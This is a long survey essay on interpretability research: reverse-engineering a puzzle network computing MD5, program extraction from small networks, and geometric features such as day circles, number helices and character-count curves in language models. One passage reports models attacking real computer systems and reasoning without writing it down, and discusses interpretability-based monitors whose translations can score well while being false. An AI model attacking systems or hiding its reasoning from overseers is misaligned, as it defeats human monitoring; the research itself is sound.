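Jane Street, a trading firm, published a network as a puzzle and gave solvers all the weights. Solvers also had one example, the input "vegetable dog" with the output 0, and a suggestion to start with the last two layers. They didn't know what the network computed or what would count as a solution.

Alex, a university student who solved it, saw at once that every weight was a whole number, so somebody had designed the network by hand. The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 stored targets. For a number v and a target t, they compute

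ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

If v equals t, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is 3 too high, it is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, and if v is too low, all three terms are 0. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if every number matches. Alex now had to find an input that produces the targets.

He spent hours tracing connections through the earlier layers without finding a part he could understand. Then he tried to solve the network by computer as a system of equations. He removed neurons that only passed a value along and merged duplicates, which reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver never finished. A different solver, for true-or-false variables, cut 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day and then made no further progress.

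At that point he stopped analysing the network and thought about its designer. He reasoned that a good puzzle would need a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The standard examples are hash functions, which turn a text into a short code, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of common ones. The network's layer widths followed a pattern that repeated 32 times, which was consistent with a hash function. He then ran some text through the network, computed several hashes of the same text, and found that the MD5 hash matched the numbers in the second-to-last layer.

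Alex could explain the middle of the network only after he recognised the algorithm. He had Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of its variables, and searched the network's 32 blocks for neurons with the same values. He found many, and also found a bug that made the network compute the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. He spent two days tracing the bug to the first seven layers. Jane Street had not known about the bug, and finding it did not help him solve the puzzle. He solved it by searching pairs of English words until he found one with the right hash. An earlier search had failed because his list of 10,000 words was too short.

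*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) reports that the answer is "bitter lesson" and that the network has 2,721 layers. A solver who suspects MD5 needs only the last two layers to find the answer. Finding it is therefore a weak test of understanding, since a solver could do so without explaining the other 2,719 layers. Alex's work on the bug is better evidence that he understood them, because he could explain where and why the network departs from MD5.

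If the network had computed an unpublished hash, the repeating widths would have been just as visible, but there would have been nothing to compare its output with and no list of variables to look for. Working without a hypothesis, Alex had greatly compressed the network but explained very little of it.

### Turning networks into programs automatically

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to take the human guess out of the process. Their method, MIPS, trains a network on examples of a task and converts it into a Python program. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of activations, the hidden state, after each item. MIPS has four steps:

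1. Search for the smallest network that does the task without errors.
2. Rewrite the hidden state in simpler coordinates, adjusting the weights so that the network still computes the same function.
3. Look for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states.
4. Search for short formulas that describe how these numbers change.

The second step, the change of coordinates, can make the program much simpler. For the task of summing the last five numbers, MIPS produced a program that stores five numbers and adds them. Without the change of coordinates, the program was full of constants such as 198, 483 and −187.

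The third step uses the spacing between hidden values. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which matches the four possible values of two bits. MIPS tried every assignment of bit pairs to clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry, as in addition on paper.

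Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the program was always right. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including sums, differences, several parity tasks and simple physics simulations. It failed at finding the largest or smallest number so far, at all three majority tasks and at balanced parentheses. In some failures, noise put a few wrong entries in the table of states, which was enough to make the search for an exact formula fail. In the majority tasks, the network stored information in continuous values rather than the whole numbers MIPS looks for.

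MIPS also missed running addition modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, although it solved modulo 3. One possible reason is that it has no built-in way to handle states arranged in a circle. If a network placed five states at the corners of a pentagon, they would fit neither a grid of whole numbers nor a set of bits. This can't be the whole reason, since four or eight states could have been encoded as bits.

MIPS does not need prior knowledge of the task or its mathematics, but it depends heavily on prior knowledge of the form of the answer. The researchers also selected tasks that they thought such networks could learn, and dropped any that the networks failed to learn perfectly.

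*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a similar method for small transformers. The method first rewrites the transformer as a program in a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. This program is enormous, so the method deletes whatever has no effect on the output and, where it can, replaces the remaining tables of weights with simple operations from a library. For finding the most frequent character in a text, the resulting two-line program counts every character and outputs the one with the highest count. The method often worked on transformers that still succeed on inputs longer than those in training, but failed on transformers that do not. This fits Casper's suspicion that only some networks contain a short program, and researchers can guess which ones do by testing them on longer inputs before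 trying to explain them.

### AlgZoo: a known task and an unknown mechanism

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Nothing about the tasks is secret. The group has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest of these that its researchers more or less understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into trying to understand another with 432 parameters, but did not succeed.

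These are recurrent networks with a very simple design. After reading a number x, the network updates its hidden state h, and after the last number it gives each position a score:

new h = ReLU(Wh + ux)
scores = Vh

W, u and V are the learned weights. The smallest network has two neurons, reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. The researchers found that a version with hand-picked weights is always right:

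new h₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x)
new h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x)
scores = h₁ − h₂ for the first position, h₂ − h₁ for the second

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the hidden state is (3, 0) after the first and (2, 0) after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. For any two numbers, h₁ − h₂ ends up equal to the second number minus the first.

The trained network is slightly inaccurate. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and in each the difference between the scores is a weighted difference of the two inputs. In four wedges, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights on the two inputs should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network fails when the inputs are almost equal. This predicts an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which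 is very close to the measured rate.

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region separately would have been too much like brute force, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to analyze several regions at once. They again built a better version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

### The features in the 432-parameter network

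The larger network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check, so the researchers looked for features. After rescaling the neurons, they noticed two that take almost no input from the other 14. Their updates are approximately

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

For the numbers 3, 7 and 5, starting from zero, this gives

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
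|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Their sum is the largest number so far.

Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number is below the maximum. In the last row, this difference is 2. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number before the latest one. In the last row that number is 7, and without it the maximum is 5, so neuron 6 is 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and then the new maximum is the second-largest number.

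The researchers extended the idea and built a 22-neuron network by hand. It computes, for each of the ten numbers, the maximum of the other nine, and is 99% accurate. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot be doing all of this in the same way. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match them to parts of the handmade network. The approximations also get worse for the more complicated neurons.

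Knowing the task helped here, since someone looking for a second-largest number will readily recognise a maximum. But the researchers couldn't tell from the task what a network with too few neurons for the tidy solution would do instead. For modular addition and permutations, they could get a list of possible building blocks in advance from a mature theory. No comparable list exists for the ways a small recurrent network can find the second-largest number, even though the idea is much easier to understand.

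### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center uses an unusual standard, which requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from the weights without running the network on sample inputs. A crude estimate is easy to make. For example, 10% is a reasonable guess for an unexamined network that chooses among ten positions. A good estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

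Sampling is hard to beat. If a network's true accuracy is p, then testing it on n random inputs gives an estimate with an average squared error of

p(1 − p) / n

For p = 0.953 and n = 1,000, the typical error is about 0.7 percentage points. An explanation that may use as much computation as 1,000 runs of this tiny network has to match that accuracy. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers suggest adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies. For the smallest network, they needed only a handful of operations to match the accuracy of tens of thousands of samples. For the network with 32 parameters, they roughly matched sampling. They have no competitive estimate for the network with 432 parameters and would regard one as a major breakthrough.

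They also use a stricter measure, surprise accounting, which counts the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. Finding that a weight is positive, when it could equally well have been negative, adds one bit. The total for the smallest network is about 40 bits, of which 22 are for the two pairs of weights that nearly match. The researchers call a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training needed to select the network. They think 40 bits plausibly meets this condition, but they did not measure how many bits of optimisation training needed.

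This standard arguably requires more than understanding normally means. A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate how often it will fail to start. The field would normally count finding running maxima in five neurons as a good partial result. Researchers can also meet the standard without much insight, as they did for the smallest network by checking the regions one by one. They themselves say that "interpretability" may not be the right name for their approach.

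The objection is weaker for the 432-parameter network, because most of its neurons have no explanation. An estimate also tests whether an explanation captures the trained network's compromises, which a description of an ideal algorithm leaves out. The handmade network is right 99% of the time and the trained one 95.3%, and predicting that difference requires an account of those compromises. The estimate does not have to be a proven lower bound, unlike the guarantees for permutation networks, so it can be made without assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves open.

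*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) explains why such estimates are wanted. When a computer experiment in mathematics or physics has a surprising result, people eventually learn to predict it from the way the system works. But nobody can predict a large language model's score on a set of maths problems without running it, so nobody can tell which changes in the inputs would make it fail. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC, estimates a chance of about 10% that it achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

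### Later attempts on the network

Two readers took up the challenge after the release. One found that the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a simple formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared.

The other, Keane, went further by setting every number except the two largest to zero. On these simpler inputs the network was always right, and its behaviour was easier to see. The hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence, so its angle depends on how long ago a number arrived, and the output weights turn that angle into a position. A smaller shift distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. Keane also found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy.

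This picture differs from the running maxima, and it was found by examining the hidden states with standard tools such as PCA rather than by guessing from the task. But Keane had mostly observed these regularities by running the network, and one of the challenge's organisers replied that an estimate would have to deduce them from the weights. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step for a given pair of positions. Once that pattern is fixed, the ReLUs act linearly and the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. In those matrices, two or three directions account for most of the variation in the scores. Keane has not reported an estimate of accuracy for the original task, where the other eight numbers are not zero.

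Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) describes an attempt by the Alignment Research Center to estimate a model's accuracy from its weights. The model outputs the largest of several numbers. In 2026 the organisation turned to an easier problem, networks with random weights, and ran a public contest on it with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants had to predict the average activation of each neuron in the last layer more accurately than sampling could within a fixed computation budget. The announcement calls the same goal for trained networks "remarkably hard". Existing methods beat sampling on wide random networks but fail as depth increases. The second phase, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closed on 17 October 2026.

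### AI systems as a source of guesses

If the hard part is finding a good hypothesis, a language model trained on most of the published mathematics and computer science might supply one. Alex's solution is an early, modest example. He worked out himself that the puzzle needed an irreversible function. ChatGPT then suggested candidates that any textbook lists, and Gemini saved him the work of writing MD5.

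Michaud and colleagues ran a more direct test. They gave GPT-4 Turbo example inputs and outputs for each of the 62 tasks, without access to a network, and asked for a program. With three attempts per task, it solved 30, including 11 that MIPS had missed, such as finding the largest number so far. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. For common tasks, knowledge of existing programs can therefore replace analysis of the network. But a correct program doesn't show that the network works the same way. For example, a program that finds the second-largest number is easy to write, but writing one has not explained how the 432-parameter network does it.

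Newer systems test their guesses on the network itself. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built agents that describe what activates a feature in a language model. An agent starts with a description based on the texts that activate the feature most. It then writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs the model on them, and revises the description where it fails. An agent first described one feature as responding to expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but after revision it recognised that the feature responds to informal French. When several descriptions do equally well, the agent reports them all and marks the feature as possibly having more than one meaning.

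A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revised descriptions competed with a single original, so if all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence that revision can help. All three models are well behind the best ones available by late 2026, so we can't infer much from these results about what current agents could do.

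The agents also start from a basis that someone else chose, either single neurons or the entries of a sparse autoencoder. They guess what a single direction responds to, whereas the hard guesses in modular addition and the permutation networks were about how directions work together. An agent could propose that five directions form a clock, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did not test such hypotheses.

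The estimation contest allowed unlimited use of language models, and its organisers describe it as partly a test of how far that approach can go. One entrant recalled that OpenAI's Sol model found no significant improvement on its own. Christiano reports that researchers at the Alignment Research Center already use AI extensively, and the organisation is hiring someone to automate more of its work. The Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are small networks, released monthly, with a known task and an undisclosed algorithm. They would suit a more controlled test, in which agents receive a new network's weights before anyone has published an explanation the agents could have read.

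## Language models: structures found and structures recognised

A language model learns a huge number of skills at once, so nobody can write out its task as a table, as one can for modular addition. Researchers have still found circles, helices and curves inside these models. Usually an automatic method produced candidates and a person recognised the pattern, but how much each contributed varied a lot.

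### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction. They call such a feature irreducible if it cannot be split into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. A circle is an example. For a point on a given circle, the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the two are not independent, and this remains true however the axes are rotated.

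Their search used sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models. It had four steps:

1. Group the dictionary directions that point in similar ways.
2. Rebuild the model's activations from one group at a time.
3. Score each resulting cloud of points by how strongly it resists being broken down.
4. Plot the clouds along their principal components and look at them.

A dictionary tends to split a circle into separate directions, so the first step groups these directions to recover the circle. In GPT-2, one group contained a circle of the days of the week in calendar order, and another contained a circle of the months.

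The first three steps used no knowledge of calendars. In the fourth, a person saw which word had produced each point and recognised the order. Someone unfamiliar with calendars might still have noticed seven clumps on a circle, but would have had little idea what the model used them for.

Engels and colleagues ran their causal test on a circle they had fitted themselves, which they knew to look for because of the clustering. They asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, which amounts to addition modulo 7. GPT-2 is too weak for such questions, so they used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used the correct labels to fit the circle to the activations for each starting day, then moved an activation to another day's place on the circle and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did, for months as well as days.

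Engels and colleagues also report that the circles represent time as continuous, including moments between one day and the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) returns to this question in Llama-3.1-8B and argues for a different structure. One of its tests uses 6,720 sentences that hedge between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The sentences cover all 21 pairs of days and five levels of relative confidence.

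The seven days would lie on a circle whether the model moves along a ring or gives each day its own direction from the centre, so the original plots could not have distinguished the two. A sentence split evenly between two days can help distinguish them if the days are far enough apart. If the model moves along a ring, the sentence should land on the arc between the two days, at the full radius. If each day has its own direction, an even mixture lands at the midpoint of the straight line between them. For neighbouring days, that midpoint is at 90% of the radius, which is hard to tell from the ring, but for days three apart it is at 22%.

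### A helix for numbers

For numbers, the analysts supplied much more. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) put whole numbers in order, took the model's activation for each one, and applied a Fourier transform. The strongest waves repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The activations also grew steadily with the number along one direction. They combined these into one formula with nine parts: the number itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. They call the whole representation a helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

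This is how the formula represents 37, 48 and their sum:

| Part | 37 | 48 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | 48 | 85 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° |

In every row, the first two entries add up to the third, ignoring full turns. The model could therefore add by rotating, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they took the idea from Nanda and colleagues.

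The data determined which periods stood out, but people supplied the ordering of the numbers, the choice of waves and the proposed algorithm. Probably no one would have tried this formula before the work on modular addition.

For the causal test, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with the values that the formula predicts. At the last position before the answer, a nine-parameter helix for a + b worked better in some layers than the best 27 dimensions from principal component analysis. Among the parts that mattered most in one model, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn it into an answer.

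They take the helix for a + b as compelling evidence that all three models they studied use the Clock. The helix is good evidence that the models represent the sum in this form, but weaker evidence about how they compute it. If a model stores its results the way it stores other numbers, any method of adding would produce the same helix. The evidence from the permutation networks had the same gap, because their hidden layer contained the right matrices but the networks had not necessarily multiplied any.

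### Does arithmetic rest on heuristics instead?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to a seemingly incompatible conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which looked at single MLP neurons in several models, including GPT-J, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied. Most of the neurons that mattered for arithmetic followed a narrow rule, such as being active when an operand is in a certain range or when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by some number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer scores highest because it fits many rules. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem hurt the model's performance more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

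Much of the conflict between the helix and the bag of rules disappears because a neuron that reads from the helix can act as a rule. Suppose its input is the period-10 wave that peaks at numbers ending in 5. The wave is 1 at those numbers and 0.809 at their neighbours, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.9 responds only to numbers ending in 5, which is a remainder rule. With the period-100 wave that peaks at 50, the same threshold gives a neuron that is active from 43 to 57, which is a range rule. It would also be active from 143 to 157, though the straight-line part of the helix could prevent that. Sorting neurons by when they are active will therefore reveal a bag of rules, even in a model where fitting waves to the activations reveals a helix.

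The two accounts differ on how the sum is computed. The Clock applies one method to every pair of numbers, whereas separate rules could cover some pairs well but leave gaps at others. A rule about only one operand also cannot add the two numbers by itself. Neither study rules out that many narrow rules together build the helix for a + b. In that case, whether to call the process an "algorithm" would depend on how much irregularity one is willing to ignore.

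### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives words and word fragments as identity numbers, which do not directly give the length of a line. It has to count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", does not fit because it needs nine characters, including its space.

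They first worked from hypotheses and made little progress. They had trained probes to read quantities they expected the model to track, but realised afterwards that these were not the ones it represents cleanly. They then turned to a dictionary of 10 million features. Two features stood out on the last word of the aluminum prompt, one active when the line had roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other when it had roughly 45 to 65.

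To find the rest of the family, the researchers calculated the average activation of each feature at each character count and kept those that varied smoothly and by a large amount, which left ten. The dictionary had been trained without any labels for lines, but it had 10 million entries, and the researchers picked out these ten by sorting on a variable they already suspected was relevant.

Usually two or three of the ten features are active at once, and later ones replace earlier ones as the line gets longer. This suggested that the counts lie along a curve, so the researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In those six dimensions, the averages formed a long, twisting curve that the ten feature directions followed closely.

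A linear probe, which looks for one direction along which activations increase with the count, explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A curve that advances in one direction while twisting in others can give a score like that, but an analyst who ran only this test would have accepted the simpler hypothesis that the model counts along a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the curve in two ways. Deleting the six-dimensional space from one early layer had a large effect only where the next item in the text was a line break. They also replaced the activation for 42 characters with the average activation for other counts, and the model's prediction about the line break changed accordingly, even when they changed only those six dimensions.

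The curve clarified a step that was obscure when described with ten separate features. The model has a similar curve for the width of the line. Some attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the count is a certain number of characters below the width. Several heads do this for different distances, and together they estimate how many characters remain. Described in terms of features, the same step is a large table of connections between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra size of this description a "complexity tax", and say they could avoid it here because they knew which variable to plot. They expect avoiding it to be much harder for concepts that nobody can express as a number.

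The curve's twists also need careful interpretation, because in a simple model they arise whenever many points, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. If the points form a circle, shifting them along it leaves the table of similarities unchanged, so the table's main eigenvectors are the slowest Fourier waves. A few smooth waves in a PCA plot may therefore mean only that neighbouring values are alike. The number helix shows more than this, since its periods of 2, 5 and 10 make numbers similar that are not neighbours.

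*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-breaking setup on open-weight models. Model size alone did not determine which ones could do the task. The study also compares features that track position with their descriptions from an automatic labelling system, and reports cases where the labelling failed. Such systems usually work from a few texts in which a feature is active, and the number of characters since the last line break is easy to miss in those texts.

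### How much of a dictionary depends on the run

In these cases, people recognised patterns among the entries of one dictionary, and another training run might have produced different entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. The TopK design was less stable than the older design, which penalises total activation strength. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations and should not be read as a list of the features the model really has.

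The size of the dictionary also affects which entries an autoencoder finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and others were finer versions of entries it already had. A second autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, split single entries further, for example dividing an entry for Einstein into pieces such as "scientist" and "Germany". A small dictionary therefore misses some information, but enlarging it does not lead to a final set of indivisible parts.

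Disagreement between dictionaries is less damaging to the counting curve than to the individual features. Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count features in dictionaries of several sizes, although some split according to line width. If two dictionaries divide a curve at different places, their features will not match, but both sets will lie along the same curve. No one has shown how often disagreements between dictionaries have this harmless cause.

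More worryingly, the tests used to judge features can rate them as interpretable even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random, untrained weights. Automatic tests rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, and words are already sparse and meaningful, so a feature that responds to one word looks interpretable. Features from trained models tended to be more abstract, but the usual scores did not reflect this.

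Any claim about structure in a trained model can be tested by running the same analysis on an untrained network. The weekday circle should pass this test, because an untrained network would place Monday between Sunday and Tuesday only by chance. Interventions also help, because an untrained network has not learned to answer questions about the day after tomorrow, so there is no correct answer for an intervention to change.

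Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend dictionaries in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They point out that most of the disappointing results came from tasks in which the concept was given in advance, such as detecting harmful requests or steering a model towards a topic. Someone who can name the concept can collect labelled examples and train a probe, which will usually outperform a dictionary. The successes came from tasks where nobody had a list of concepts to start with, such as finding steps in a model's computation and suggesting hypotheses about large collections of text.

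The line-breaking study fits this description well. The researchers already had the concept of counting characters, but they did not have the right probes until they used the dictionary to find where to look. Still, the unknown concepts that Peng and colleagues have in mind are limited to ones that the analyst had not thought of but can put into words once a feature points to them. A dictionary entry for something that no one has a word for would look like a failed feature.

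### Back to neurons

If dictionaries are this unstable, one alternative is to return to neurons, the units that the network already has. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) had argued against this, stating that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The evidence at the time was strong. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project in the same year found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

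Cammarata attributes much of this to poor tools and ordinary flaws in old architectures. The standard example was the image classifier InceptionV1, whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also helped discover the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, but now thinks this was a misreading because no later part of the network uses that combination.

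In language models, Cammarata attributes many of the apparent mixtures to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The history connects detections that would otherwise look unrelated, but whether they count as one thing is still a matter of judgement. Cammarata warns that the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job depends on this judgement and on the threshold for weak activations.

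Tigges and colleagues apply a stricter check by testing whether a written description predicts what a neuron does. AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy when, for example, the passages are about Colorado. In a more informative test, the model simulated the neuron word by word. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments.

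inneratom-ai raises a problem with the kind of model they used. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each word fragment to a few of many groups of neurons, so a neuron sees only a selection of the text. In two such models, sorting the same fragments with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the tidiness there came from the sorting. This has not been checked in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router depends less on which word it is given.

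Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, ask what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. A neuron in an MLP layer always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the word "John" both in a text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in a text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention "John".

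They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output vector kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, and they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved were generally related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens, which estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) explain that the J-lens averages the model's sensitivity to small changes over many positions in a text, and that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. They improved it by fitting separate averages to clusters of activations and mostly discarding the bad clusters. Both versions express their results in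 words, so they suit a neuron that adds "John" but would reveal much less about one that adds a quarter turn to a circle.

Neurons have proved useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering models with selected neurons works about as well as using trained methods. The selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 100 neurons that controls whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

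Analysts who use the neuron basis still need to search for circles and curves. The day circle, the number helix and the counting curve are all in the residual stream, where the mathematical argument for single coordinates does not apply. Many attention heads build the counting curve together, each contributing part of its bend. Even with a complete and accurate list of what every neuron does, someone would still have to notice that a hundred of them form a clock. Using the neuron basis leaves the analyst with one less choice to make and removes the dependence on random seeds that came with it, but the analyst must still recognise most of the structure.

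### Translating activity into words

Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer aim mainly for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions it can measure. Some of the researchers behind the modular addition and weekday results co-wrote the announcement. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety within 18 months.

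Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking". Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

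Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one of these tools. It has the same outline as a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of active entries. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes a description. Another copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, measured by

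1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Their translators reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method needs no list of concepts, and it has found things that people were not looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The method's translations suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

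They also ran a causal test on a rhyme. The model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the translation mentioned rabbits before the model had written the line. They changed the rabbits in the text to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often chose "mouse" or "house", but the change worked only about half the time.

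The descriptions can get details wrong. For example, a description produced from a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring words.

A good score does not rule out much worse errors. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports experiments on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that change how training begins. Normally, both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of texts. In one experiment, they learned instead from false statements Claude wrote about the texts. A judge found 99.3% of the resulting translator's claims implausible, yet it scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal translator. Training also reduced the normal translator's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

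One likely reason is that the last part of each description quotes the most recent words of the text, which alone allows a fairly good reconstruction. The false statements may also differ from text to text in ways that the second copy learns to decode. In either case, the score measures whether the description carries information from one copy to the other, which may differ from what a human reader takes from it. The method can partly recover from a bad start. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into all its summaries, training removed nearly all of it. Praise for Carthage took up space without helping the reconstruction, whereas a false statement can still encode useful information.

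Even an accurate translation could leave out the structures described above. If a translator writes "Tuesday" whenever the model's activation represents Tuesday, and likewise for the other days, the second copy can rebuild every activation by storing only seven, and the score is perfect. But each description covers one activation, while the circle is a relation among all seven, so no description would mention the circle or explain that the model adds two days by rotating it.

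The translator also starts from Claude's summaries, which are in ordinary language, and a penalty during training keeps its output readable. As a result, the text cannot easily express a quantity that people have never named. Such a quantity could appear as a clumsy paraphrase, be hidden in odd word choices that the second copy can decode, or remain in the 20% to 40% of the variance that the text does not recover.

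## Science and games: tasks whose structure humans do not fully know

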